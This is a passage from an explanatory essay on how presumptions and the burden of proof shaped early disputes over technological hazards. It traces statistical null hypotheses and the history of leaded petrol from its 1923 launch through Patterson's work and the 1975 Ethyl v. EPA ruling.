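# How the choice of default hypothesis shaped early debates over new technological hazards

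## What is a default hypothesis, and why does it matter before there is evidence?

A default hypothesis is the assumption that people act on until evidence settles whether a technology is dangerous. People have to choose one whenever a new product or experiment arrives before research on its effects, and they have chosen differently in different cases. In 1925 the makers of leaded petrol argued successfully that they should be free to sell it unless someone showed that it harmed the public, although workers had already died making the additive. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, even though no such experiment had harmed anyone.

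The assumption can stay in force for a long time. In *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States regulates risky technologies, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) estimate that it took about twenty-five years to gather persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT, and longer for lead and asbestos. Governments normally improve their policies by trial and error, but with a delay that long, the trial may expose millions of people before anyone notices the error. By then, some of the damage, such as a poisoned aquifer or an extinct species, is more or less permanent.

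### Presumption, burden and standard of proof

The vocabulary for these disputes comes from law and debate. Richard Whately, an English clergyman, set out much of it in *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). He described a presumption as "such a pre-occupation of the ground" that a position stands until somebody gives a sufficient reason against it. The side with the presumption wins if nobody proves anything, though it is not necessarily more likely to be right. The other side has the burden of proof, which is the duty to produce evidence that would overturn the presumption.

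Whately's main example was the prisoner awaiting trial. Presuming him innocent means requiring his accusers to make their case. The court has not concluded that he is innocent, or it would have to release him at once, and it does not assume that most people who come to trial are innocent. Whately compared the advantage of this presumption to a fortress. Troops who could hold the walls against any attack may lose if they march out to fight in the open. Similarly, a man who could have answered an unsupported charge by simply denying it may raise suspicion by offering weak evidence of his innocence. When both sides have equally thin evidence, the result can therefore depend on which side has to make its case.

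The definition applies well to technology, but Whately's rules for deciding where the presumption lies do not. He gave it to every existing institution, because change is not good in itself and whoever wants it should justify it. He also gave it to every book, which courts should treat as harmless until somebody proves something against it. And he held that every restriction is an evil, so its defenders must show that it is necessary. All of these rules apply to a new chemical. Its maker should have to justify it because it is a change, but the regulator should have to justify a ban because a ban is a restriction. After ten years on the market, the chemical is also part of the established order, which gives it another claim to the presumption. Whately accepted that one presumption could rebut another, but he gave no general way to tell which should prevail.

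The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to overturn the presumption. *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle* (Adelman, 2004) quotes a classic 1970 statement on this choice by Justice John Harlan of the US Supreme Court. If criminal courts convicted whenever guilt was more likely than not, instead of requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt, they would free fewer guilty people and convict more innocent ones. Harlan thought the choice of standard should reflect how bad each mistake is. The same applies to a regulator who has to prove harm. Switching between these standards would change many of the regulator's decisions, even though the regulator would still bear the burden of proof.

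### False positives and false negatives

A false positive means restricting a technology that turns out to be harmless, and a false negative means allowing one that turns out to be harmful. With the same evidence, a rule that makes one error rarer makes the other more common, so reducing both requires better evidence.

The economist Talbot Page argued in 1978 that for toxic chemicals, a false positive forfeits the modest benefits of one product, while a false negative can bring a catastrophe that far outweighs them. According to the National Academies, Page proposed balancing the expected losses from the two errors instead of trying to eliminate either one. Adelman cites the argument that it is fairer for industry to bear the losses when regulators are too strict than for the injured and their families to bear them when regulators are too lenient. That seems right for a solvent with ten substitutes,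 but it is much less clear for a medicine, where an unnecessary ban also leaves people ill. Adelman grants that over-regulation sometimes does the greater harm.

### Why "no effect" is only a starting point

Scientists also have a default hypothesis, and it is easy to mistake for a finding. *Milk, Tea, and Statistics* retells a story that the statistician Ronald Fisher used to explain it. Fisher's colleague Muriel Bristol said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. One correct answer would prove little, since a guesser is right half the time. Fisher assumed that she was guessing, and asked whether her answers were too good for that to be plausible. He called this assumption the null hypothesis, and wrote in 1935 that it is "never proved or established, but is possibly disproved".

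Toxicologists usually start in the same way, by supposing that a pesticide does nothing. They then calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they observed. If the answer is under 5 percent, they report the result as statistically significant. Supposing "no effect" is convenient because it yields a definite prediction, whereas "some harm" covers harms of every size. The 5 percent threshold is also a convention, which Adelman traces partly to ease of calculation. A statistically significant result does not mean that harm is 95 percent certain, a confusion that Adelman finds even in a federal appeals court's 1976 ruling on leaded petrol. A result that is not significant gives no reason, by itself, to think the pesticide is safe.

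Suppose, for example, that a chemical gives a rare disease to 1 in every 100 people exposed to it, and that nothing else causes this disease. If researchers examine 50 exposed people, the chance that they find no cases is 0.99^50, or about 60 percent. Yet the same chemical would make a million people ill if 100 million were exposed. The researchers would need to examine about 300 exposed people to reduce the chance of finding no cases to 5 percent.

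Most diseases have other causes, which makes a chemical's effect much harder to detect. If 10 in 100 people get the disease anyway and the chemical raises that to 11, researchers would need to study nearly 15,000 exposed people and as many unexposed people to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. The chance of detecting an effect of a given size, if it is real, is called the power of a study.

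Low power is common in practice. The medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients when the reported calculation called for 1,800. If the difference that the doctors cared about was real, the trial had a 5 percent chance of detecting it. A test at the usual significance level finds a difference about that often when none exists, so the trial's result gave almost no information. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective. Altman and Bland recommend that researchers report the range of effects compatible with their data. For the 50 healthy people above, that range runs from no risk to a risk of about 6 in 100.

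They also listed suspected hazards for which the public was being told there was "no evidence", including antimony in cot mattresses as a cause of sudden infant death and the transmission of BSE, or mad cow disease, from cattle. Seven months later, the British government announced a probable link between BSE and a new fatal brain disease in people. The mattress theory had been described in the same way, but an expert inquiry found nothing to support it when it reported in 1998.

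Statistics does not require the null hypothesis to be "no effect". Adelman points out that textbooks advise choosing the null hypothesis whose mistaken rejection would be the more serious error, but that researchers in practice choose "no effect" regardless. Adelman recommends equivalence testing instead, in which researchers begin by assuming that the harm exceeds some tolerable limit and need data to show that it is smaller. If researchers set the limit at 1 in 100 and apply both methods to the same 50 healthy people, they will find no evidence of harm with the ordinary test and no evidence of safety with the equivalence test. When a study is too small to be informative, its result depends mostly on which assumption the researchers started with.

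### What "the default" can refer to

In disputes over technology, "the default" can mean what people believe about a hazard, what the law permits while nobody knows whether it is dangerous, or who must do the research and pay for it. Arguments often shift between these meanings, even though the three defaults may differ. In Whately's example, the court presumes the prisoner innocent, but the jailer keeps him locked up until the trial, and everyone involved may privately think he is guilty.

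Page's *A Framework for Unreasonable Risk in the Toxic Substances Control Act* (1981) explains that the Act, passed in 1976, required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to find that a chemical "presents or will present an unreasonable risk" before restricting it. Chemicals already in use were therefore presumed safe, and their use could continue unless somebody showed harm. This presumption was a legal default rather than a belief that the chemicals were safe, since for most of them nobody had grounds for a belief either way. Grandjean's *Science for precautionary decision-making* cites a 1984 National Research Council finding that 78 percent of the chemicals in heaviest production lacked even minimal toxicity data.

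The Act set a lower standard for requiring research. The EPA could require a company to test a chemical after finding that it "may present" an unreasonable risk, so a product could stay on sale while its maker paid to investigate it. But even that finding required some of the evidence that the tests were supposed to supply. Congress amended the Act in 2016, after decades of complaints about this arrangement.

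The default is reversed for new medicines. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, cites the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs as a long-standing American example of a presumption of hazard, which keeps an activity restricted until someone shows that it is safe. Even a manufacturer that is entirely confident in a drug has to run the trials before selling it.

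For Sachs, it matters who bears the burden of proof in large part because a firm that must show its product is safe has to research it. Similarly, Whately had noticed that people who grew up with an established faith seldom asked what its grounds were, because nobody had made them, while converts had asked from the beginning. A company already selling a profitable product is in much the same position as the established church.

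Grandjean's counts suggest that university scientists have mostly not filled the gap. From 2000 to 2009, close to 9,000 articles in 78 environmental and toxicology journals dealt with lead. Thirteen widely produced chemicals that the EPA had singled out as badly in need of data had 352 articles between them, and five had none. Making manufacturers do the research would produce more data, but manufacturers have a stake in the results, and Grandjean lists independence from vested interests among the main worries about research on hazards.

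### Innocent until proved guilty

For most of the industrial era, new products were allowed by default. *The Burden of Proof*, in Chemical Engineering and News, describes the old practice as accepting any new product that could survive in the marketplace, so long as nobody had convincingly shown it to be harmful: "Technology was considered innocent until proved guilty." The article also reported that the burden of proof was shifting to the innovator, and that even cars, pesticides and detergents now had to be justified.

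In American law, much of that questioning came in the 1970s. The 1976 Act took five years to pass, and for new compounds it introduced what *From Microbes to Men* (1976), a legal commentary, called anticipatory federal regulation. The aim, according to Resources' *Controlling Toxic Substances*, was to identify dangers before a chemical became established in the economy. Whately's presumption for existing institutions survived in many of the new laws, at least for existing hazards. Under these laws, as the Cato Institute's *Exorcists versus Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* observes, old risks continued until an agency set a standard for them, while new ones had to pass a screening first.

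Some resisted going further. The Hudson Institute's *Technological Innovation* argued that complete advance assessments of complex projects are often not feasible, and said its authors had never seen one that would justify going ahead because all the effects were understood. If that is right, a demand for full proof of safety amounts to a ban, whatever its supporters intend. This is a good objection to requiring full proof, but a weaker one to asking innovators for some evidence. The reversal was also only partial. *The Precautionary Principle in Action*, a text that California's environmental agency included among its documents in 2003, still complained that chemicals and companies often seemed to have more rights than citizens. In 2011, Sachs still described an American system in which the government usually had to prove the risk.

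### Four disputes

The disputes over leaded petrol and recombinant DNA can be usefully compared with two others, over CFCs (the spray-can and refrigerant gases that scientists suspected of thinning the ozone layer) and over experiments that some people feared could destroy the Earth. In all four, people had to act before the evidence was in and left a record of their reasons, but the presumption did not always favour the same side. These cases were chosen for their contrast and good records, so they are not a random sample of the technologies that people once feared, most of which have left little trace.

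An author's choice of cases can determine the lesson in advance. Grandjean's chapter belongs to *Late lessons from early warnings*, a European Environment Agency casebook about hazards, such as lead, for which prevention mostly came too late. Its readers will come away worried about false negatives. Morone and Woodhouse instead set out to explain why the United States had avoided catastrophe. They studied risks including recombinant DNA and the ozone layer, and reported "a surprisingly intelligent process". We cannot use either collection, or four famous disputes, to estimate how often a warning about a new technology turns out to be right.

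## Why was leaded petrol allowed until someone could prove harm?

Leaded petrol went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, on 1 February 1923. Its makers had no experimental data on whether it would harm the public, and no federal agency had the power to keep it off the market. Critics therefore had to prove that it was dangerous, and most of the data available to them came from the companies selling it or from studies those companies had paid for.

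### What the lead did

The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records verbatim how Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors, explained the engineering at the federal conference. A petrol engine gets more work from its fuel if the piston compresses the mixture of petrol and air more before the spark lights it. With ordinary American petrol, however, high compression made the mixture burn sixty or seventy times too fast, which caused an audible knock and could damage the engine.

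Kettering's team looked for a fuel additive to stop the knock. Iodine worked at a concentration of about 3 percent and aniline at about 2 percent, but neither was available in large enough quantities. Tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound that dissolves in petrol, worked at about one-thirteenth of 1 percent. It left lead oxide on the spark plugs, so the team added a bromine compound that kept the plugs clean by carrying the lead out of the engine and into the air.

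### On sale without safety data

The Public Health Service had a chance to test leaded petrol before it came into ordinary use. In October 1922, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Service of "a serious menace to the public health" and said he expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets (Rosner and Markowitz, *A 'Gift of God'?*, 1985). An assistant surgeon general wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year. The director thought ordinary use would show whether the fuel was a risk, and that the Service could rely on industry for data in the meantime.

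Surgeon General Hugh Cumming asked the chairman of du Pont, which was to manufacture the additive, whether anyone had considered its effects on public health. Thomas Midgley, who led the fuel research at General Motors, replied that they had considered the effects very seriously, although "no actual experimental data has been taken". Even so, he was confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

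According to *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005), Midgley had also received private warnings from researchers at MIT, Harvard and Yale, and from Charles Kraus, a chemist who had worked on tetraethyl lead for years and called it "a creeping and malicious poison". Kraus nevertheless produced Standard Oil's first supply.

In 1923 General Motors agreed to pay the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust from leaded petrol on animals. By August 1924 the contract required the Bureau to submit its papers for approval to the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had just formed to sell the additive.

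### Deaths, bans and a suspension

Undiluted tetraethyl lead enters the body through the skin and lungs and attacks the brain. In late October 1924 it killed five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, and caused tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms in another 35. Reporters then uncovered earlier deaths at a General Motors plant in Dayton and a du Pont plant in Deepwater, New Jersey. The day after the last Bayway victim died, the Bureau of Mines released its preliminary results, indicating that exhaust posed little danger to the public.

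The deaths were weak evidence that petrol containing only 1 part of the additive in 1,300 was dangerous, but they prompted health officials in New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey to ban the fuel. Rosner and Markowitz list New York State as having a ban too, but its health commissioner told the 1925 conference that the state had forbidden only the concentrate and had restricted the diluted fuel. A motorist who filled up legally in Buffalo could be punished on reaching New York City, which kept its ban for more than three years. Federal law favoured the seller until someone proved harm, but local authorities could evidently reverse that presumption.

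Ethyl stopped supplying the concentrate to filling stations, where attendants had been splashing it on their hands and faces, and had it mixed into the petrol in bulk. The company suspended distribution of the additive on 5 May 1925, after about 300 million gallons of leaded petrol had been sold. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, calls the suspension a "masterful public relations exercise". It probably was, but it also stopped most sales for about a year.

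### The conference of 20 May 1925

Cumming opened the conference by saying that his Service had no authority over interstate shipments of tetraethyl lead, even if the substance proved harmful. States and cities could restrict it, but he did not expect that to be necessary because he had received assurances that the companies would stop if the evidence went against them.

Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physiologist whom General Motors had hired to investigate the poisonings, said on the record that distribution would end "from that moment" if anyone could show that "an actual hazard" existed from handling leaded petrol or from its exhaust. But he said nobody should throw away a material so useful for saving fuel "on the basis of opinions".

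This became known as the Kehoe rule, under which a useful product stays on sale until critics prove actual harm. Kehoe did not say how many people would have to fall ill, or how severely, and nobody outside the company could enforce the promise. Nriagu quotes Alan Loeb's argument that the rule suited Ethyl whether or not the fuel was harmful. If it was harmless, the company would have been right to sell it, and if it was harmful, proof would take a long time and the public would bear the risk until then.

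Frank Howard of Standard Oil, who also spoke for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that only proof of harm, not fear, could justify giving it up. He thought most of the facts presented at the conference favoured the fuel.

Some evidence supported allowing leaded petrol. Henry Vaughan, Detroit's health commissioner, interviewed 170 men who had handled the fuel or the concentrate for an average of eleven months. Nine had been sick, and only one had blamed the petrol, though he later withdrew the complaint. Vaughan pointed out that cars killed about one person a day in Detroit and nobody had banned them. Emery Hayhurst, of Ohio's health department, asked thirteen city health departments for reports of illness. Eleven replied, and none knew of any. Sixty years later, Rosner and Markowitz found from Hayhurst's correspondence that he had also been a consultant to Ethyl.

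Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, thought such surveys were almost worthless. He doubted that one good doctor in a thousand would recognise mild poisoning from inhaled lead. Doctors in the hat-making town of Danbury had failed to recognise mercury poisoning even in men whose hands shook too badly to lift a glass of water.

David Edsall, dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, had a more basic objection. "We are dealing here not with tetraethyl lead but with lead," he said, and doctors had been recording the effects of lead dust for a hundred years. Bureau of Mines researchers had run an engine on petrol with five times the usual dose of tetraethyl lead, and after six months the dust in their test chamber was 10.5 percent lead. Edsall expected lead dust to collect in garages too. He concluded that there was a hazard, and that only long, careful studies could show how large it was.

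Much of the conference concerned this point. Kehoe treated leaded petrol as a new product with no record of harm, so he considered worries about it to be opinions. Edsall saw it as a new way of spreading an old poison, so he thought the evidence against it already existed. Edsall had the stronger argument, although it did not establish what dose people would receive. Hayhurst reasonably argued that the amount of lead in open streets might be too small to matter.

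Henderson estimated that if all the lead left through the exhaust, someone who spent ten hours in a busy street would inhale about half a milligram. He cited an estimate that 1 milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning in time. Joseph Aub of Harvard worked out that putting the additive in all American petrol would spread 50,000 tons of lead over the country each year, and said that somebody should first prove that this was not poisonous.

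Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, thought regulation could not solve the problem. An employer might control conditions in a factory, she said, but "how are you going to control the whole country?" Edsall made the same point about house painters, who worked separately and ignored warnings, which was why governments were starting to take lead out of paint.

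M. DeM. Touart, whose New York hospital had treated poisoned workers, proposed the opposite of Kehoe's rule. He said the fuel was "under suspicion" and should stay off the market until someone showed conclusively that it was not poisonous. Some of his patients had lead in their stools but no symptoms, so he suspected other people had been poisoned without knowing it. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a group that campaigned on industrial disease, also wanted conclusive proof of safety. That standard was as hard to meet as Kehoe's, and perhaps harder, since no study can exclude every small effect.

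Haven Emerson, a Columbia professor of public health, said that officials should not act until the laboratory and clinical findings were reasonably conclusive, but that in future no possibly dangerous chemical should be sold until its harmlessness was beyond doubt. These principles are compatible for a product that is not yet on sale, but the first lets a product already on sale stay there until the findings are reasonably conclusive.

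Henderson noted that if petrol were a food, a federal bureau would already have full authority over it. He asked the conference to support legislation that would at least let the government investigate other substances and advise the public about them. The delegates did not include this in their resolution. They asked Cumming to appoint seven experts, who would use only public money and report by 1 January if possible. They also endorsed Ethyl's suspension in the meantime.

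The result was close to a conditional default, a presumption that a named test or date can reverse. For a few months the fuel was mostly off the market, pending a specific study with a deadline. But the suspension depended on the company's consent, and the federal government could not have extended it.

### Was there really no alternative?

The case for keeping lead was much stronger if nothing else could stop engine knock. Midgley told chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was "the only material available" for this. But according to a colleague of Kettering's, Hamilton told Kettering during a break in the conference that there were thousands of better things to put in petrol, and he offered her twice her salary if she could name one.

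Kettering himself knew of several alternatives to leaded petrol. He had just told the conference that alcohols and aromatic compounds such as benzol, now called benzene, allowed high compression without knocking. Kovarik found that Midgley had discussed such fuels in a 1922 paper and had called alcohol "the fuel of the future" in an internal memo. A few months after the conference, Howard wrote to Kettering that benzol blends were "equal or superior" to leaded petrol in preventing knock. About two dozen other countries routinely used blends of petrol and alcohol.

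*Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (Kovarik, 1994) presents lead as a choice among viable options, and the 2005 article gives a commercial reason for that choice. In 1923, Midgley calculated that leaded petrol could take a fifth of the market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

The industry's best argument for lead over alcohol was the quantity needed. Kettering expected Americans to use 12 billion gallons of petrol in 1925. Treating all of it would have taken about 9 million gallons of tetraethyl lead. A blend with 10 percent alcohol, the lowest proportion that Kovarik gives as equivalent to leaded petrol, would have taken 1.2 billion gallons of alcohol, and someone would have had to build an industry to supply it. Price was less of an obstacle. At the 10 to 20 cents a gallon that the Ford company quoted, the alcohol in each gallon of blend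 would have cost a cent or two, compared with about a cent for the lead.

Benzol was also dangerous. Most of the guinea pigs that breathed high concentrations of its vapour in the Bureau's tests died. Howard pointed out that benzol blends made up 70 percent of Baltimore's motor fuel in 1923. When the chairman turned to the city's representative, the representative said that his department had not investigated.

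Midgley's claim was therefore false as he stated it. A narrower claim, that no other known additive could treat the whole petrol supply in such small amounts, was probably true in 1925. The difference matters because the consequences of wrongly banning leaded petrol depended on what would have replaced it. According to the New York *World*, the organisers had planned to hear from people with rival additives, but decided at the last minute that the subject was outside the conference's scope.

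### Seven months, 252 men

The expert committee can hardly be called a panel of company men. It included Edsall and Reid Hunt, a Harvard pharmacologist who had privately warned General Motors about the fuel. Clark, who had raised the alarm in 1922, worked on the chemical analyses.

Its main constraint was time. As the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) explains, the January deadline left only a few months for observation, so the investigators looked for people who had already been exposed. They found them in south-western Ohio, where some drivers had used leaded petrol since 1923 and were still using it. They examined 252 men in five groups:

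| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary petrol | 36 |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling ordinary petrol | 21 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling leaded petrol | 57 |
| Workers exposed to lead dust in industry | 61 |

The last group, men known to be absorbing lead, was a check on the method. If the tests could not detect lead in them, a negative result in the other groups would mean nothing. The investigators measured the lead in the men's faeces and looked for stippled red blood cells, an early sign of lead's effects. They also tested the men's wrist and finger strength, which lead can reduce, and sampled the dust and air in garages.

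They found some stippling and slight storage of lead, but no obvious lead poisoning from the petrol. In January 1926 the committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline", provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use. A second conference adopted the report unanimously. Hamilton and Burnham were both listed as attending.

The study was well designed to find harm that was common among working men and appeared within about two years. If none of the 134 men exposed to leaded petrol had clear poisoning, the true rate of poisoning could still have been as high as about 2 in 100. The investigators examined no women or children, and they could easily have missed men who had fallen ill and left their jobs.

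The committee's estimate of what the general public would breathe was even weaker. Hunt based it on an engine test at Ethyl's own laboratory, in which 70 percent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Kovarik objects that an engine cannot store lead indefinitely, and reports that independent researchers found far more lead in city air in the 1960s.

The committee knew much of this. Its members warned that conditions might become very different if the fuel came into wide use, and that longer experience might reveal poisoning or less obvious chronic disease in susceptible people. They said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged Cumming to ask Congress for money to continue it. One member, the Yale public health professor C.-E. A. Winslow, also recommended an intensive search for additives that contained less poisonous metals or no metal.

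The committee nevertheless followed the Kehoe rule. It looked for sufficient grounds to prohibit the fuel and found none. The evidence from the same 252 men would not have justified declaring the fuel safe over a lifetime either, and Nriagu notes that the committee never did so. But newspapers widely reported that the committee had found the fuel safe, and sales resumed in June 1926.

### Who looked for harm afterwards

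The government did not continue the study. Kehoe later explained that because the committee had found no evidence of immediate danger, "it was thought" that the industry should pay for further work, under the supervision of the Public Health Service. The committee's finding was thus used as a reason to drop the public research the committee had insisted on. Money was probably part of the reason too, as the Service had earlier lacked funds for the first animal experiments and left them to the Bureau of Mines.

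Kehoe did the follow-up himself, for Ethyl, and reported in 1928 that he found no evidence of a hazard. He became Ethyl's medical director while running a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati that the lead industry had built and equipped. According to Nriagu, the industry also paid his salary, except for a dollar a year from the university. Kehoe told the university's president that the laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead for workers and the public.

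This protected the presumption of safety even without any falsified results. Critics had to prove harm, but they had few data of their own, and Kehoe's work largely determined what would count as proof. He had found lead in nearly all the men he tested in 1925, including men from a city where nobody had sold leaded petrol. Edsall and Aub assumed that his measurements were wrong, because their own groups rarely found lead in unexposed people. Kehoe came to believe that lead was naturally present in the body, that the body excreted as much as it took in, and that lead did no harm below a threshold. He set that threshold for adults at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood, about the level at which doctors began to notice symptoms.

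Anyone who accepted these ideas would count lead in a person's blood as evidence of harm only if the person was also visibly ill. This standard excluded the slow, indefinite illnesses that Edsall had described in 1925 and the committee had feared. The geochemist Clair Patterson did not show until the 1960s that "normal" levels of lead were largely the result of pollution.

Until then, officials had little independent research to consult. In 1959 a committee advised the U.S. Public Health Service on a proposal to raise the limit on tetraethyl lead in petrol by a third. To prepare, its members read publications including the proceedings of the 1925 conference and the study of 252 men in Ohio.

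## What reversed the presumption on leaded petrol fifty years later?

The U.S. Public Health Service accepted the higher limit on tetraethyl lead in 1959, and by the early 1970s Americans were burning more than 270,000 tons of lead a year in petrol, according to Nriagu. The government began to cut this use only after a geochemist discredited the main argument for the fuel's safety and Congress changed what regulators needed to show. The best-known study of harm to children came out in 1979, three years after the courts upheld the cuts.

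### "Typical" and "natural" lead

Clair Patterson, at the California Institute of Technology, had used lead isotopes to calculate the age of the Earth. He measured amounts so small that traces of lead in ordinary air, water and chemicals could ruin a result. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, describes how Patterson filtered his laboratory's air, purified its water and reagents, and had experimenters wear gowns and masks. Other laboratories, including Kehoe's, were contaminating their own samples without realising it.

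*Getting the lead out* (Smith, 2015) recounts that most experts then believed nature and industry contributed roughly equal amounts of lead. Kehoe called the lead he found in ordinary people "normal", which readers could easily take to mean natural and therefore harmless. In a September 1965 paper, Patterson distinguished a typical level, meaning one that is common at present, from a natural level, meaning what people would have had if nobody had ever mined and smelted lead.

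Nobody could measure the natural level of lead in the human body directly, because everyone alive was contaminated. Patterson estimated it from calcium. Soil contains about 2,000 times as much calcium as lead, but plants take up calcium and largely exclude heavier metals, and animals exclude still more of them. He used barium, a heavy metal that behaves chemically like calcium, to judge how strongly plants and animals filter out such metals. In *Lead Pollution*, an essay from the late 1960s, he put the ratio of calcium to lead at about 12,000 in uncontaminated plants and 500,000 in uncontaminated mammals. An adult body holds roughly a kilogram of calcium, so it should hold about 2 milligrams of lead. The average American had about 200 milligrams, according to *About lead in the atmosphere*, an About Science radio interview.

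This was a long chain of inference, and Kehoe complained that Patterson had chosen the metals that suited his argument. But Patterson checked the result against other metals close to lead in the periodic table, and even a tenfold error would still have left typical lead levels far above natural ones.

He also estimated how much lead people absorbed from each source. Caltech's *Lead*, a summary published that October, gives these figures in micrograms per day:

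| Source | Natural | Typical in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| Air | 0.004 | 10 in cities, 1 in the country |
| Tobacco (a pack and a half a day) | none | 10 |

A non-smoker in a city was therefore absorbing about 30 times the natural amount of lead. Isotopes helped to trace the source. Lead from Los Angeles air, San Diego petrol and snow high on Mount Lassen had the same isotopic mix, which differed from that of lead deposited on the nearby sea floor in prehistoric times.

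### Why this undid Kehoe's argument

Kehoe's evidence that the body excreted as much lead as it took in came from volunteers who collected duplicates of everything they ate and drank, along with all their urine and faeces, sometimes for years. Patterson objected that Kehoe had not measured the lead the men breathed in, and had assumed that they excreted all of it. If nobody stored lead, it was hard to explain why the average American carried 200 milligrams of it. A balance between intake and output also shows only that the amount of lead in the body is steady, and that amount could still be harmful.

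Patterson thought the argument for a safe threshold was circular, because Kehoe counted only the obvious poisoning that doctors recognised in factories. Kehoe's comparison groups were also doubtful. One consisted of workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle tetraethyl lead, and another of Mexican villagers who cooked and ate from lead-glazed pottery. Kehoe replied that he had reported the pottery himself and that it released very little lead.

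Patterson estimated that natural blood lead was below 1 microgram per decilitre. The average American had about 25, and doctors generally associated classical poisoning with about 80, although some put the threshold as low as 50. He concluded that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult", which was probably doing some harm.

Patterson had not shown that anyone was ill at 25 micrograms. Kehoe answered that what mattered was whether the body could handle the lead, not whether there was more of it than in primitive times. These are separate questions, but Kehoe's reassurance rested partly on the claim that people had always lived with lead. That was no reason to presume safety if they had lived with a hundredth as much, as Patterson argued.

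Kehoe reviewed the paper and recommended accepting it, so that Patterson could speak "in such a way as to display these faults". According to Patterson, visitors from Ethyl then offered him research money in the hope of favourable results. He turned them down and afterwards lost his funding from the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

### The Senate hears both men

In June 1966, Surgeon General William Stewart testified before Senator Edmund Muskie's subcommittee on air and water pollution that low exposures to lead might cause subtle but serious effects, and that children and pregnant women might be especially vulnerable. Needleman suggests this may have been the first time the government had put such a concern on record.

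The U.S. Senate's *Stenographic Transcript of Hearings* (1966) records Kehoe testifying on 9 June that lead in petrol was "not a present hazard" and that nobody had investigated any other air pollution problem so intensively. He relied mainly on thirty years of observing lead workers. Where employers kept exposure below the recommended limits, he had seen no poisoning, shortened lives or detectable milder injury. He conceded that this was not absolute proof. His observations were useful evidence about men healthy enough to hold factory jobs, but they could not show much about small children.

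Muskie had to ask Kehoe several times whether it would be desirable, for health alone, to replace lead with a substitute that did the same job and was clearly not toxic. Kehoe said he could not assume one existed, because "we must investigate every material that we introduce into our environment". Nobody had held leaded petrol to that rule in 1923. Kehoe was applying a presumption of hazard to substitutes while defending a presumption of safety for lead. He eventually agreed to trade "any risk for the certainty of safety".

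They also argued about whether the air was getting worse. Kehoe said that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the Second World War, largely because people burned less dirty coal. Muskie pressed him on the effect of having more cars on the road, and Kehoe accepted that lead levels in Los Angeles would very likely rise. A recent survey had found an average of 2.5 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air there, and 25 on the freeway.

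Patterson testified about a week later. He cited average blood lead of 17 micrograms per decilitre in cities and 11 outside them, and attributed the difference to the air. Both figures were lower than the national average he had used a year earlier, which shows how rough the measurements still were. He also rejected a sharp threshold, arguing that the body responds to lead gradually and that classical poisoning is only the extreme case. When Muskie asked whether it was logical to classify lead levels as natural, typical or contaminated, he replied, "Not if your purpose is to sell lead."

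Patterson was especially critical of health agencies for studying lead with the companies that sold it. California's health department took part in one such study, which in 1965 found no cause for alarm. By Patterson's account, he persuaded the governor to order a review, and in 1967 the department used the same data to conclude that leaded petrol was raising blood lead levels in city residents.

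### "Will endanger"

The Clean Air Act amendments of December 1970 gave the government the power that Cumming had lacked in 1925. The new Environmental Protection Agency could control or prohibit a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The House of Representatives had wanted the agency to make specific findings from medical and scientific evidence before acting, but the final law required it only to consider such evidence.

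A separate clause let the EPA restrict fuels that damaged pollution-control equipment, without having to prove anything about health. Lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers were about to install, so in January 1973 the agency required many filling stations to sell unleaded petrol.

The health rule took longer. The EPA announced in January 1971 that it was considering one and proposed it a year later. It then concluded that determining exactly how much airborne lead was dangerous was virtually impossible, and rewrote its case around people's exposure to lead from all sources. A 1972 report from the National Academy of Sciences had not settled the matter. According to Needleman, none of its committee members had worked on airborne lead, and industry scientists drafted important sections. In October 1973, after environmental lawyers sued, a court gave the EPA thirty days to decide.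 The agency found "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, particularly children, and ordered refiners to reduce lead to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon over five years.

Ethyl and other companies challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. A three-judge panel struck it down by two to one in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, and published its reasons in January 1975. Judge Malcolm Wilkey held that the EPA had to show that petrol added a measurable amount of lead to the body, and that this added amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population. The agency could take other sources of lead into account, but Wilkey thought past harm was the "best (and only convincing) proof" of future harm. He feared that without it, regulators could act on the wildest speculation.

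The D.C. Circuit panel's ruling against the EPA came close to writing the Kehoe rule into law. Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (1975) warned that the ruling demanded "a high quantum of proof" and would seriously impede health regulation. Schulz (1975), in *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response*, objected that the panel was asking for ordinary factual findings on a matter that required prediction.

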